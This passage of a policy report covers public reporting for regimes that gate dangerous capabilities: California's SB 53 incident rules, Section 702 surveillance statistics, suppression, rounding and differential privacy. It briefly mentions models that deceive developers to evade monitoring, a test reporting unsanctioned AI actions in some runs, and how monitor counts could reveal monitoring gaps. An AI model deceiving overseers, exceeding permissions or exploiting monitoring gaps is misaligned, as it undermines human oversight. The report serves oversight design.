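4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack.

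The threshold is very high. Even the theft of the most dangerous model's weights would not fall into the first category until somebody was hurt. The retailer's stray probe would fall well short of the threshold. If the Select Agent Program used a similar rule, none of its 273 releases in 2024 would have counted, because nobody fell ill. Only the fourth category covers events that have not yet caused harm, and a developer has to decide for itself whether the deception revealed a materially greater risk.

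A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

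The law's redaction rules apply to the documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is a good rule because it lets readers know that something was withheld. But the trade secrets exception lets a developer withhold a fact for commercial reasons even if no attacker could use it.

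From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. Given the definitions, the first total could easily be zero. That would be good news about catastrophes, but readers could learn little from it about how often safeguards had failed. The law does not require the report to give a denominator. Also, so few companies train models of this size that removing their names may not hide which one had an incident.

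Congress considered a much weaker approach in the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a House bill introduced in 2024 that did not pass. The bill would have told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to bring companies and researchers together to consider a voluntary system for reporting serious AI incidents. It would also have had NIST adapt its public database of software flaws to cover AI.

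| | Select Agent Program | SB 53 | House bill of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary, if a system followed |
| Trigger | Any theft, loss or release | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Substantial incidents, still to be defined |
| Recipient | The federal program | California's emergency office | Undecided |
| Public figures | Annual totals with breakdowns | Annual anonymised summary from 2027 | None required |

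Voluntary reporting can work well for near misses if reporters get protection in return, as pilots do, but it is a poor way to compare companies because the most candid one will look the most dangerous. Reports of serious events could be compulsory, and reports of smaller ones voluntary and protected. Under SB 53, California's emergency office may recognise a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that instead.

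### What a denominator adds

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Without the other two numbers, readers could not tell whether the model misbehaved constantly or almost never. With them, readers can calculate that 8.2 per cent of runs had at least one such action. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 15.6 per cent, which overstates the share of runs affected because some had more than one action.

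The totals still don't show how the actions were distributed across runs. One of the ten runs might have had ten actions and the other nine one each, or most of the runs might have had two. In the first case, a developer would look for a rare event in which one action led to others, and in the second, a more regular pattern of behavior. Publishing the number of runs with one action, two actions and so on would distinguish the two cases without revealing what the model did or how to reproduce it.

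A denominator also lets readers judge how uncertain the rate is. If the runs were independent and similar, 10 bad runs out of 122 is compatible with a true rate between about 4.5 and 14.4 per cent. If a later model had 6 bad runs out of 122, it might be safer, or the difference might be due to chance. If testers instead found 20 bad runs in 1,000, the count would double but the rate would fall to 2 per cent.

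Companies would find it harder to choose a denominator for ordinary use, which isn't divided into separate runs. The retailer's five testers might send the model 100 short questions one day and leave it working alone all night the next. Counting users would treat both days alike, and counting requests would give the overnight work almost no weight. Hours of autonomous work would be a better denominator for stray probes, while the number of accounts would suit stolen passwords. A company that reports six stray probes in 30,000 hours one year and nine in 90,000 the next has had more incidents but half the rate. It should publish both the count and the rate, because suppliers were probed more often even though the rate fell.

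## Growth in access and use

Use of a restricted capability can grow a great deal without any change to the rules, because approved users can do more with the access they already have. The most detailed public record of such growth covers Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad through American communications companies, without a court order for each person. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, 30 per cent more than in 2023.

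### Targets, orders and searches

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the categories of intelligence that agencies may collect and the procedures they must follow. Once the court agrees, analysts choose the targets. They must write down why each phone number or email address is likely to yield foreign intelligence, and Justice Department lawyers review their decisions afterwards, but no judge approves individual targets. The agencies can therefore add tens of thousands of targets under an existing order.

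The agencies can't target Americans, but they collect messages between Americans and the foreigners they do target. Staff can search the stored data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. These searches are the most disputed part of the programme.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Court orders, including refusals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
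| Americans' search terms: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for Americans | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of orders indicates almost nothing about scale. The court issued a single order in 2023, when the agencies had more than a quarter of a million targets. The three orders in 2025 include a refusal and a later approval of the same request. The number is more informative under the older parts of the law, which require evidence against each target. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders under those parts, for 606 targets.

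The number of targets is a better measure, though still rough. If analysts watch three email addresses without knowing that they belong to one person, ODNI counts three targets, and the total falls to one when they find out. A group counts as one target however many members it has.

The two rows of searches use different units. For the contents of messages, the agencies count each search term once a year, even if staff use it 50 times. For metadata, such as who called whom and when, the NSA counts every search. Neither row shows how many Americans the agencies looked for, because "Americans" here includes some companies, and one person might account for ten terms.

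The permitted purposes also changed during these three years. The court had approved collection on foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and in April 2024 Congress added the international drug trade. The court refused the government's first application to use the new purpose in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version that April. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help with collection. The number of targets rose by 9 per cent in 2024, before the court approved the new purpose, and by 20 per cent in 2025. ODNI doesn't divide targets by purpose, so outsiders can't tell how many relate to the drug trade.

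### Six years of FBI searches

The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations. These targets made up 3.67 per cent of all targets in 2024 and 3.02 per cent in 2025, or between 10,500 and 10,800 each year. Almost all of the recent growth was therefore in targets whose data the FBI does not receive. But the FBI works inside the United States and has more reason to search the data for Americans. The figures below come from ODNI and from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

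| Year to 30 November | Americans' search terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | First year available on the present method |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers must approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | FBI starts removing duplicates from its count |
| 2023 | 57,094 | FBI closes one of the databases used for these searches to Section 702 data |
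| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval of every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI begins recording searches made through a filter it had not counted |

The change in counting explains very little of the fall after 2021. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives the totals on the old method, which included duplicates, as up to 3.4 million in 2021 and about 200,000 in 2022. That is a fall of 94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent on the new method. Comparing the old-method total for 2022 with the new-method total of 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of 71 per cent, but using the new method for both years gives 52 per cent.

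A single investigation explains much more of the fall. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran huge batches of searches in a case about foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. These accounted for the "vast majority" of that year's increase of 2.1 million searches. If that means at least 80 per cent, and the case produced few searches the next year, the end of the case accounts for about 60 per cent or more of the fall from 2021 to 2022. The year to November 2020 is therefore a fairer starting point, and the count fell by 86 per cent over the next two years.

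New defaults and rules probably account for much of the 86 per cent drop. Until the summer of 2021, FBI systems searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and some agents searched it without knowing. The FBI reversed the default in June and August. The change protected Americans' privacy, but some of the searches it removed were unintentional, so the drop doesn't prove that agents had become more careful. In June the bureau also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. One earlier batch had covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that nobody had analysed why searches declined, so it isn't known how much each change contributed.

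Batch searches can also inflate the count, because if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The FBI ran 3,486 searches in batches in the year to November 2025, equal to nearly half the year's total of 7,413, so the number that concerned Americans may have been well below that total.

The April 2024 law gets more credit than the dates support. At the previous year's average pace, the FBI would have used about 22,000 terms between 1 December 2023 and 20 April 2024, when the president signed the law. It used only 5,518 in the whole year, so its pace before the law was at most a quarter of the previous year's average. Closing the database in September 2023 and the penalties for careless searching that the FBI introduced that year may have helped.

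A low count can also be a bad sign. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general's staff that agents might be failing to run searches they should run, and so missing threats. They blamed paperwork, constant audits and fear of what some employees called "FISA jail". But none of the witnesses who conduct searches admitted to being reluctant to run them.

### The filter that escaped the count

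In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers who check the FBI's searches learned of a filter in the bureau's main database. An agent reading a foreign target's email could open a list of the people who had been in contact with that address, pick one and read that person's messages. If the person was American, this was a search for an American, but the system did not treat it as one, so it did not record the search or require approval or a written reason.

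The lawyers told the surveillance court about the filter, studied it for several months, and concluded that using it was a search under the law. The FBI switched it off in early 2025, then restored it after changing the system to record each use. The lawyers thought most past uses were probably lawful if the original search was, since the filter only narrowed the results. They could not check this because the system had not recorded those uses.

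The number of missing searches is unknown. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year after the new law, so the published total of 5,518 terms works out to two to four per person. If each of them had used the filter to pick out four more Americans, the true total could have been at least double the published one. The error could also be small, because those names might already be in the count. The notes to ODNI's latest table of FBI searches explain how it treats test searches but don't mention the filter.

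Mislabelling may have hidden other searches. In 2021 Justice Department reviewers found more than 60,000 searches that FBI staff had mislabelled, over 90 per cent of them by marking an American's details as a foreigner's. These were a small number compared with the 2021 total of nearly three million, but about ten times the total for 2024. As a reported total falls, errors that were once too small to matter can exceed it.

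### How Congress used the figures

Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) describes searches of Americans' information as a focal point of the debate that led to the 2024 law. According to Just Security, a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House by one vote that year. The law extended Section 702 for only two years, so Congress had to return to the question in April 2026.

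By then both sides were using the fall in FBI searches. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told The American Prospect that the 2024 reforms had had "a very substantial positive effect". The intelligence agencies' fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, advertised a 94 per cent drop from 2022 to 2025. That figure is accurate, but the choice of years draws attention away from a 34 per cent rise between 2024 and 2025, which the FBI had reported to Congress in a letter of 11 March. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) published the figures from the letter but gave them as counts for December 2024 and November 2025, when each was a total for a whole year.

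Critics replied that the totals for 2024 and 2025 were incomplete because of the filter. Just Security also cited the low number against the government's earlier argument, made when searches exceeded 200,000 a year, that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, which Just Security says would remove 62 to 98 per cent of the applications. For 7,413 search terms, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications. The court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, so the lower figure looks manageable, but the higher one would multiply its work about tenfold. Critics also hold that the Constitution requires a judge's approval however few searches there are.

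The figures did not lead Congress to agree on renewing Section 702. On 17 April, the House rejected a five-year deal and an 18-month renewal, then settled for an extension to the end of the month (Kim, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, 2026). On 29 April, it voted 235 to 191 for three more years without a warrant requirement (KIOS, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). The Senate would not take up that bill because it also banned a government digital currency, so Congress passed a 45-day extension instead (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). In June, a Senate vote failed, and a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting Director of National Intelligence threatened another attempt in the House. CBS News reported disagreement about what a lapse would mean in practice (*A key spy authority,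 Section 702, is expiring*, 2026).

### Measures that reveal expansion

Any regime should publish several figures each year, because growth that doesn't appear in one may appear in another. Under Section 702, the number of court orders didn't show that the agencies had added about 81,000 targets in two years. FBI searches fell in 2024, even though Congress added the drug trade to the permitted purposes that year.

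| Figure | Growth it reveals |
|---|---|
| Organisations with access | New bodies join under the existing criteria |
| Individual users | Approved organisations give access to more staff |
| Volume of use | The same people use the capability more |
| Permitted purposes | A power granted for one problem is turned on another |
| New tiers | Existing users move up to a more dangerous version |
| Exceptions | Special permissions become routine |
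| Renewals | Temporary access becomes permanent |
| Withdrawals | Access accumulates because few users ever lose it |

Exceptions need their own line because they can grow while the overall total looks stable, and a reader who saw only the total would not know to ask about them. The 2024 law banned FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for evidence that prosecutors must preserve or hand over in a court case. Searches under the court-case exception rose from 17 to 113 and then to 1,081 in the year to November 2025. The increase may be entirely proper, since some of this evidence helps defendants, and ODNI says the number depends on the year's cases.

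Records of refused requests for special permission also matter. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches for certain political and media figures, but the bureau records only the requests he approves, so nobody can tell whether he is a real check or approves every request. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked the FBI to record them all. The FBI declined, citing the extra resources required, and the inspector general's office replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

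The regime's operators should also list the uses their count does not cover. If they find a missing category, they should mark the affected years as incomplete until they have an estimate for it.

### When organisations double and users rise tenfold

Suppose a gatekeeper allows each approved organisation up to 75 users and changes none of its rules for two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
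| Organisations | 20 | 40 | × 2 |
| Individual users | 200 | 2,000 | × 10 |
| Users per organisation | 10 | 50 | × 5 |
| Hours of use | 10,000 | 60,000 | × 6 |

The original 20 organisations went from 10 users each to 70, and the 20 new ones brought 30 each. Two-thirds of the 1,800 extra users therefore came through organisations that the gatekeeper had already approved, without any new applications. If the gatekeeper publishes only the first row, the programme appears to have doubled, and readers can't see this growth. An AI company's access programme could also grow mainly through organisations it had already approved.

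Growth from 200 to 2,000 users gives a thief who wants to steal a login ten times as many people to deceive. Total use grew more slowly than the number of users because the average user's hours fell from 50 to 30, perhaps because many of the new users rarely need the capability. If so, the gatekeeper could withdraw access from those who hardly use it and lose little. It should also publish how many of the first year's 200 users it renewed and how many it removed, since the total doesn't show how many of them remain.

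### Does volume reveal capacity?

The risk that these figures show an adversary how much a regime can do is a weak reason to withhold a large total. A foreign official who reads that the United States has 349,823 targets still doesn't know whether he is one of them. ODNI says that it often can't explain a change in its numbers without revealing sensitive information, but it has also published more than the law required. It began publishing the FBI's search totals for 2021, when the FBI was still exempt from reporting them.

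The objection is stronger when readers can combine volume with other information. If the gatekeeper in the example also announced that six people monitor its users, an attacker could work out that each monitor watches 10,000 hours a year and conclude that he would probably go unnoticed. The gatekeeper should give the number of monitors to overseers instead. A breakdown by purpose can also be risky. If it showed that only 40 of the 349,823 targets concerned drugs, traffickers might decide that their phones were safe.

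Delaying publication helps when the figures could reveal the timing of an operation. The foreign hackers could have learned from monthly totals in 2021 when the FBI began looking for their victims, but they would have learned much less from a yearly total published months later. Delay does little to hide capacity, which changes slowly. An agency that handled 350,000 targets last year can probably handle about as many now. Delay is also a problem when lawmakers need the figures. ODNI (2026) released its report for 2025 on 1 April, less than three weeks before the programme was due to expire. Another three months would have made it too late for the April votes.

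Readers lose little from rounding if it suits the size of the number. Rounded to the nearest 10,000, the number of targets rose from 290,000 to 350,000, which still shows the growth. The same rounding would turn both 5,518 and 7,413 into 10,000 and hide a rise of about a third, so two significant figures, 5,500 and 7,400, would be better. But an adversary learns as much about capacity from 350,000 as from 349,823. Rounding mainly helps prevent readers from finding a single case by subtracting one total from another. The wide ranges in US companies' reports on surveillance demands also address this problem.

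Where the scale is sensitive, a regime can publish an index instead of totals. With 2023 set at 100, the index for Section 702 targets would be 109 in 2024 and 130 in 2025. Readers would see the growth but not the number of targets, and overseers would receive the exact totals. An index suits the drug-trade targets particularly well, because traffickers could not tell from it whether the agencies were watching 40 people or 40,000.

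## How tables of small numbers reveal secrets

A total that is safe to publish on its own can expose a single applicant when smaller numbers appear beside it. National statistics offices face the same problem with census tables. Their methods for preventing it, called statistical disclosure control, remove, merge or blur numbers so that readers can see the general pattern but can't learn about one person or company.

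### Hiding a number in a table

Suppose a regime controls access to an AI model that finds software flaws, and the regime refuses 60 applications in a year. It reports the refusals by sector but withholds the figure for water companies because the number is small.

| Sector | True number | One number hidden | Two numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Finance | 21 | 21 | 21 |
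| Universities | 12 | 12 | Hidden |
| Water | 2 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the regime hides only the water figure, a reader can subtract the sum of the other three sectors, 58, from the total of 60 and get 2. The usual remedy is complementary suppression, hiding a second number so that nobody can find the first by subtraction. If the regime also hides the universities figure, the reader learns only that the two hidden numbers add up to 14.

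The figure matters because attackers would like to know which water companies lack the model. If the country has only three water companies, all three applied and one has announced its approval, then anyone can identify the other two from the number 2. The UK's Government Analysis Function advises official statisticians to treat counts of 1 and 2 as unsafe in tables about small populations, because a count of 1 singles somebody out and in a count of 2 each member may be able to identify the other.

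Amounts are riskier to publish than counts. If the regime reported that the two water companies had asked for a total of 90 user accounts, the one that asked for 15 would know that the other asked for 75. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* gives the same example with two people's salaries. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook for statistical agencies, points out that companies expecting this kind of exposure may refuse to answer a survey or give false figures. An applicant to an access regime can't refuse to answer, but it might say less about its weaknesses.

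Outside knowledge can defeat complementary suppression. If an association of universities surveys its members and announces that the regime refused 12 of them, anyone can subtract 12 from the hidden total of 14 and learn that the regime refused 2 water companies. The regime's published rules can also help the reader. If it has said that it hides every count of 1 or 2, plus one larger count for protection, the two hidden numbers must be either 1 and 13 or 2 and 12. Since far more universities than water companies applied, the reader can guess that the smaller number is for water companies.

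The handbook's chapter on counts, sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, recommends explaining the method to the public but keeping its exact settings secret. This is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the protection weakens once the settings leak. It is simpler to merge the two sectors into one row, "universities and water: 14". Readers get the same total but can't see that one of the two numbers is tiny.

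The regime could also round every figure to the nearest 5. The table would then read 25, 20, 10 and 0, with a total of 60, and a reader couldn't tell whether the regime had refused two water companies or none. But the rows would add up to only 55. Controlled rounding fixes this by rounding some figures the other way, for example by rounding 12 universities up to 15 instead of down to 10. Large tables need special software for this, but someone could round four sectors by hand.

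### One new approval in June

Even a table with no small numbers can reveal a single case if the regime keeps updating it, because a reader can subtract one published total from another. This is called differencing. Suppose the regime publishes these running totals every month, and in June a bank announces that it has received access.

| | End of May | End of June |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations ever approved | 112 | 113 |
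| Approved for the highest tier | 30 | 31 |
| Approved with a waiver | 8 | 9 |

If the bank announced its access in the month it was approved, it must be the one new organisation. A rival can then work out that the bank has the highest tier of access and that the regime waived a requirement to let it in, neither of which the bank disclosed. Hiding small numbers wouldn't have helped, because the smallest number in the table is 8.

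Publishing every three months may solve the problem. Suppose that between the end of March and the end of June the regime approved seven organisations, three of them for the highest tier and two with waivers. The rival now knows only that the bank is one of seven. But if the bank was the only organisation approved that quarter, the rival can learn as much from the quarterly figures as from the monthly ones. Waiting for a minimum number of new cases, say ten, would be safer than publishing on a fixed date. The regime also has to stop publishing the monthly figures, or readers will use those. The Government Analysis Function suggests keeping a log of past releases so that staff can check what a new table would reveal when combined with old ones.

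Delaying publication gives much less protection. If the regime published the May and June figures a year late, the rival could still do the same subtraction, because the bank's announcement would still be online. Delay helps only if the fact has become harmless in the meantime. For instance, the bank may have needed the waiver because it lacked a certificate that it has since obtained.

Merging categories can also work. If the regime drops the rows for tiers and waivers, the rise from 112 to 113 reveals little that the bank hasn't announced. But outsiders need the waiver count to detect favouritism, so a better compromise is to publish the total every quarter and the waiver count once a year.

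The regime must also keep its categories the same across tables. sdcTools gives an invented example in which one table counts people who work under 20 hours a week and another counts those who work under 25. The first table shows 6 men and the second shows 7, so exactly one man works 20 to 24 hours. A regime would make the same mistake if it defined a small company as having fewer than 50 employees in one report and fewer than 60 in the next.

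Rounding gives only partial protection. Rounded to the nearest 5, 112 becomes 110 and 113 becomes 115, so the published total rises by five in the month of the bank's announcement. A reader who knows the rounding rule can work out only that between one and nine organisations joined, which protects the bank fairly well. But if the reader learns from another source that the bank was the only one, the rise reveals the exact totals, because only a move from 112 to 113 fits. sdcTools advises against ordinary rounding because readers can often undo it by comparing tables.

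Rounding also fails when many events belong to one organisation. If a table shows 17 incidents in a sector and all 17 happened at the same company, readers can still learn from a rounded figure of 15 that the company had about 15 incidents. The regime should therefore check how many organisations contributed to a number, as well as how large the number is.

### Reporting bands and national security letters

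A reporting band replaces an exact number with a range. The best-known bands cover secret demands for data from US technology companies. The FBI can issue one type of demand, a national security letter, without a judge's approval. The letter can require a company to hand over a customer's account details and billing records, but not the contents of messages, and the company usually has to keep it secret. Companies also receive secret orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), some of which cover message contents.

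Until 2014 the government classified even the total number of demands each company received. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, several companies wanted to publish figures to correct what they saw as exaggerated accounts of their cooperation. The government allowed some reporting in 2014, and Congress included an expanded version in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gives a company four options.

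| How often | What the company reports | Width of band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters, FISA orders for contents and other FISA orders, with some detail by legal power | 1,000 | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three kinds of demand, with less detail | 500 | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | All demands combined | 250 | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All demands combined, for a period that ended at least a year earlier | 100 | 0–99 |

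A company can therefore use narrower bands if it says less about the types of demand or waits longer to report. Under each option, it can also report, in the same bands, how many customer accounts or other identifiers the demands targeted. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024) explains that a company has to fill in every category of the option it chooses, even if the number is zero. A missing line would show that it had received no demands of that type.

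The two more detailed options also require longer delays in reporting FISA orders. The figures must normally be at least 180 days old, and a company must wait 540 days before counting the first order for a new product. Presumably this is to stop a spy from learning that the government has just begun collecting data from a service he thought was safe.

The lowest band in every option starts at zero for a similar reason. Suppose a company receives one FISA order for contents, three other FISA orders and no national security letters. Under the option with bands of 500, it reports "0–499" three times. If the lowest band were 1–499, the company would have to report 0 for the letters, and readers would know that it had received none. If the entry later changed to 1–499, they would also know when the letters began.

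The protection isn't perfect. The law gives these options to companies already under a duty of secrecy, so a reader may guess that a company using them has received at least one demand at some time. The band still hides whether it received any of a given type in that period. Readers can see growth only when it moves a company into a higher band, as when it goes from 499 letters to 500. If demands rose from 3 to 90 a year, the company would report 0–99 both times.

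### Twitter v. Garland

Twitter wanted to publish more detail, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It asked to publish exact numbers, including any zeros. The draft also used bands starting at 1, in ranges of 100 for letters and orders separately and 25 for the two combined. The FBI replied that these figures were classified. It suggested that Twitter could instead tell its users that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the restriction violated its First Amendment right to free speech.

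Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, gave the government's reasons in a written statement. He said detailed figures would show whether the FBI was collecting more or less from Twitter over time, whether it was collecting the contents of messages, and whether it had used a particular legal power on Twitter at all. An adversary could then choose the safest service. He also made a version of the mosaic argument, that if Twitter won, other companies would publish similar figures, which adversaries could combine into a picture of the whole country.

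Twitter objected that the FBI had not examined the danger of its particular report and that the restriction had no time limit. It also wanted its lawyer to see the secret evidence. The lawyer passed a background check, but the government still refused because he had no "need to know". The trial judge at first found the government's explanation inadequate, and ruled in its favour only after reading more detailed classified statements.

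The appeals court agreed with her in March 2023. Bress (2023) wrote for the court in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* that the restriction had to pass strict scrutiny, the toughest ordinary test for limits on speech. The government had to show that the restriction was narrowly designed to protect national security, and the court found that it was. Bress acknowledged that the court relied mainly on classified evidence, which the public can't read. A third judge, Lawrence VanDyke, would have reached the same result from the public statements alone. Twitter, by then renamed X, appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling a "disappointing, dangerous opinion" that could encourage broader censorship.

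The government's case for secrecy is strongest when the number is zero. A spy who knew that a service had received no demands would plausibly use it with more confidence. It is harder to see what he would do differently if he learned that a company had received between 425 and 449 demands, rather than only that it had received between 400 and 499. There may be an explanation in the classified evidence, but outsiders have to trust the judges on that.

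A regime that controls access to a dangerous capability should be careful about copying these bands. They suit situations where the existence of even one case is secret. With incidents, the public most needs to know whether any occurred, and a report of "0–9 incidents" would hide that. The regime could report zero separately and start its first band at 1.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy protects individual cases by adding a small random error to each published number. NIST (2025) describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use it, but NIST warns that a lack of standards makes it hard to judge software sellers' claims.

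Imagine two versions of the regime's files that are identical except that one includes a particular company's refusal and the other doesn't. Differential privacy requires that any published result be almost equally likely in both versions. In symbols, for a method M, files D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.65. If a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company was refused, the published number can raise that estimate to at most 62 per cent, even if the reader knows about every other case.

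For a simple count, the regime can meet this requirement by adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε. Laplace noise is a random number, usually close to zero and equally likely to be negative or positive. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, is √2 times the scale, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

An error of that size hardly matters for a large count. If the Select Agent Program had added this noise to the 273 releases reported in 2024, the published number would have had a 95 per cent chance of falling between 267 and 279. But if the regime added the same noise to its two refusals of water companies, the result could easily be anywhere from −4 to 8, and would be negative about 18 per cent of the time. The noise would protect the two companies very well, but it would make the number useless to anyone studying the water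 sector.

Unlike the rule for hiding small counts, this method stays safe when everyone knows how it works. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the regime can publish the formula and the value of ε because only the random draw has to stay secret. Readers can then use ε to calculate how much error to expect in each number.

The calculation assumes that each company adds at most one to the count. If one company could account for 17 incidents, hiding whether that company was in the data would require 17 times as much noise. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 48, making even a count of 273 much less useful.

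### How repeated releases use up the protection

Suppose the regime publishes the number of water refusals several times, adding new random noise to the true figure of 2 each time. The errors tend to cancel out, so a reader who averages the results gets closer to 2. The ε values of the releases also add up. The table shows the effect of publishing repeatedly at ε = 0.5 for a reader who initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular company was refused.

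| Releases | Total ε | Typical error of the average | Highest possible confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 88% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.8 | 99.8% |

The last column shows the worst case that is mathematically possible, and most readers would learn less. Even so, after 12 releases the guarantee gives almost no protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the regime would have to divide it among the 12 releases, which would raise the typical error in each to about 34.

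If the true number hasn't changed, the regime can avoid this by drawing the noise once and printing the same result every time. The UK used a related method, the cell key method, for its 2021 census. As sdcTools explains, it gives every record a random number between 0 and 1. To publish a count, the computer adds up the random numbers of the records counted, drops everything before the decimal point, and uses what remains to look up the noise in a table. Three records with the numbers 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 add up to 1.8, so the computer looks up 0.8. The same three records always get the same noise, even in different published tables, so a reader gains nothing by averaging.

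Running totals are harder to protect because they change. When the bank joined in June, the total rose by 1. With separate noise of 2.8 on each month's total, the difference between the May and June totals would have a typical error of 4, which would hide the bank. But the bank would also be part of the total in July, August and every later month, and each release would weaken its protection further. The regime would do better to publish the number of new approvals each month. Each organisation would then appear in only one monthly figure, so its total ε for a year of releases would be 0.5 instead of 6. Readers could still add up the 12 figures to estimate the year's growth, with a typical error of about 10.

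### Secrets that the total reveals

All these methods are designed to hide individual cases while keeping the overall pattern accurate, so they can't protect a secret that lies in the pattern. Suppose 26 energy companies applied for access and the regime refused 25 of them. The only count that looks dangerously small is the single approval. If the regime added noise, it might report 24 refusals out of 28 applications, but an attacker would still learn that almost any energy company he chose would be without the model. Rounding to the nearest 5 would be worse, because the table would show 25 refusals out of 25.

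Adding noise doesn't hide capacity either, just as rounding wouldn't hide the scale of surveillance under Section 702. The gatekeeper has to decide whether the total is safe to publish before choosing how to protect the cases within it. If it isn't, the exact figure belongs in the confidential annex.

Noise and rounding work poorly for very small regimes. Enough of either to hide one of the US pathogen panel's three projects would make the published figures useless. If the total alone is harmless, such a panel can publish it exactly and give written reasons instead of a breakdown. It could also ask the laboratories for permission to name their projects, since a laboratory may prefer an accurate public account to speculation.

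## Who checks the report

Rounding, bands and noise all protect a true number, but readers can't tell whether the number was true. Our imaginary retailer's gatekeeper reported three incidents in a year. If it had found seven and left out four, the report would look the same. Until someone independent checks the total against the files, it is only the gatekeeper's claim. Publishing the files would let readers check it themselves, but would also expose everything the gatekeeper has good reason to hide.

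Layered disclosure avoids this choice by giving more detail to fewer people.

| Layer | Who reads it | What it would contain in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone | 400 applications, 80 refusals and three incidents, with broad reasons |
| Confidential annex | Legislators or a regulator | Names of approved organisations, waivers and an account of each incident |
| Full records | An inspector or auditor | Application files, usage logs and reviewers' emails |

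The annex doesn't prove that the public report is accurate. If the gatekeeper writes both, it can leave the same four incidents out of each, and only someone who can search the records would notice. That person must also be free to tell the public the result, even if they can say only whether the totals matched the files.

### A judge with access to the files

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees how more than 600 public authorities, from MI5 to local councils, use covert powers such as intercepting messages and running informants. His office, IPCO, approves many uses in advance and inspects the authorities afterwards. In 2024 it authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

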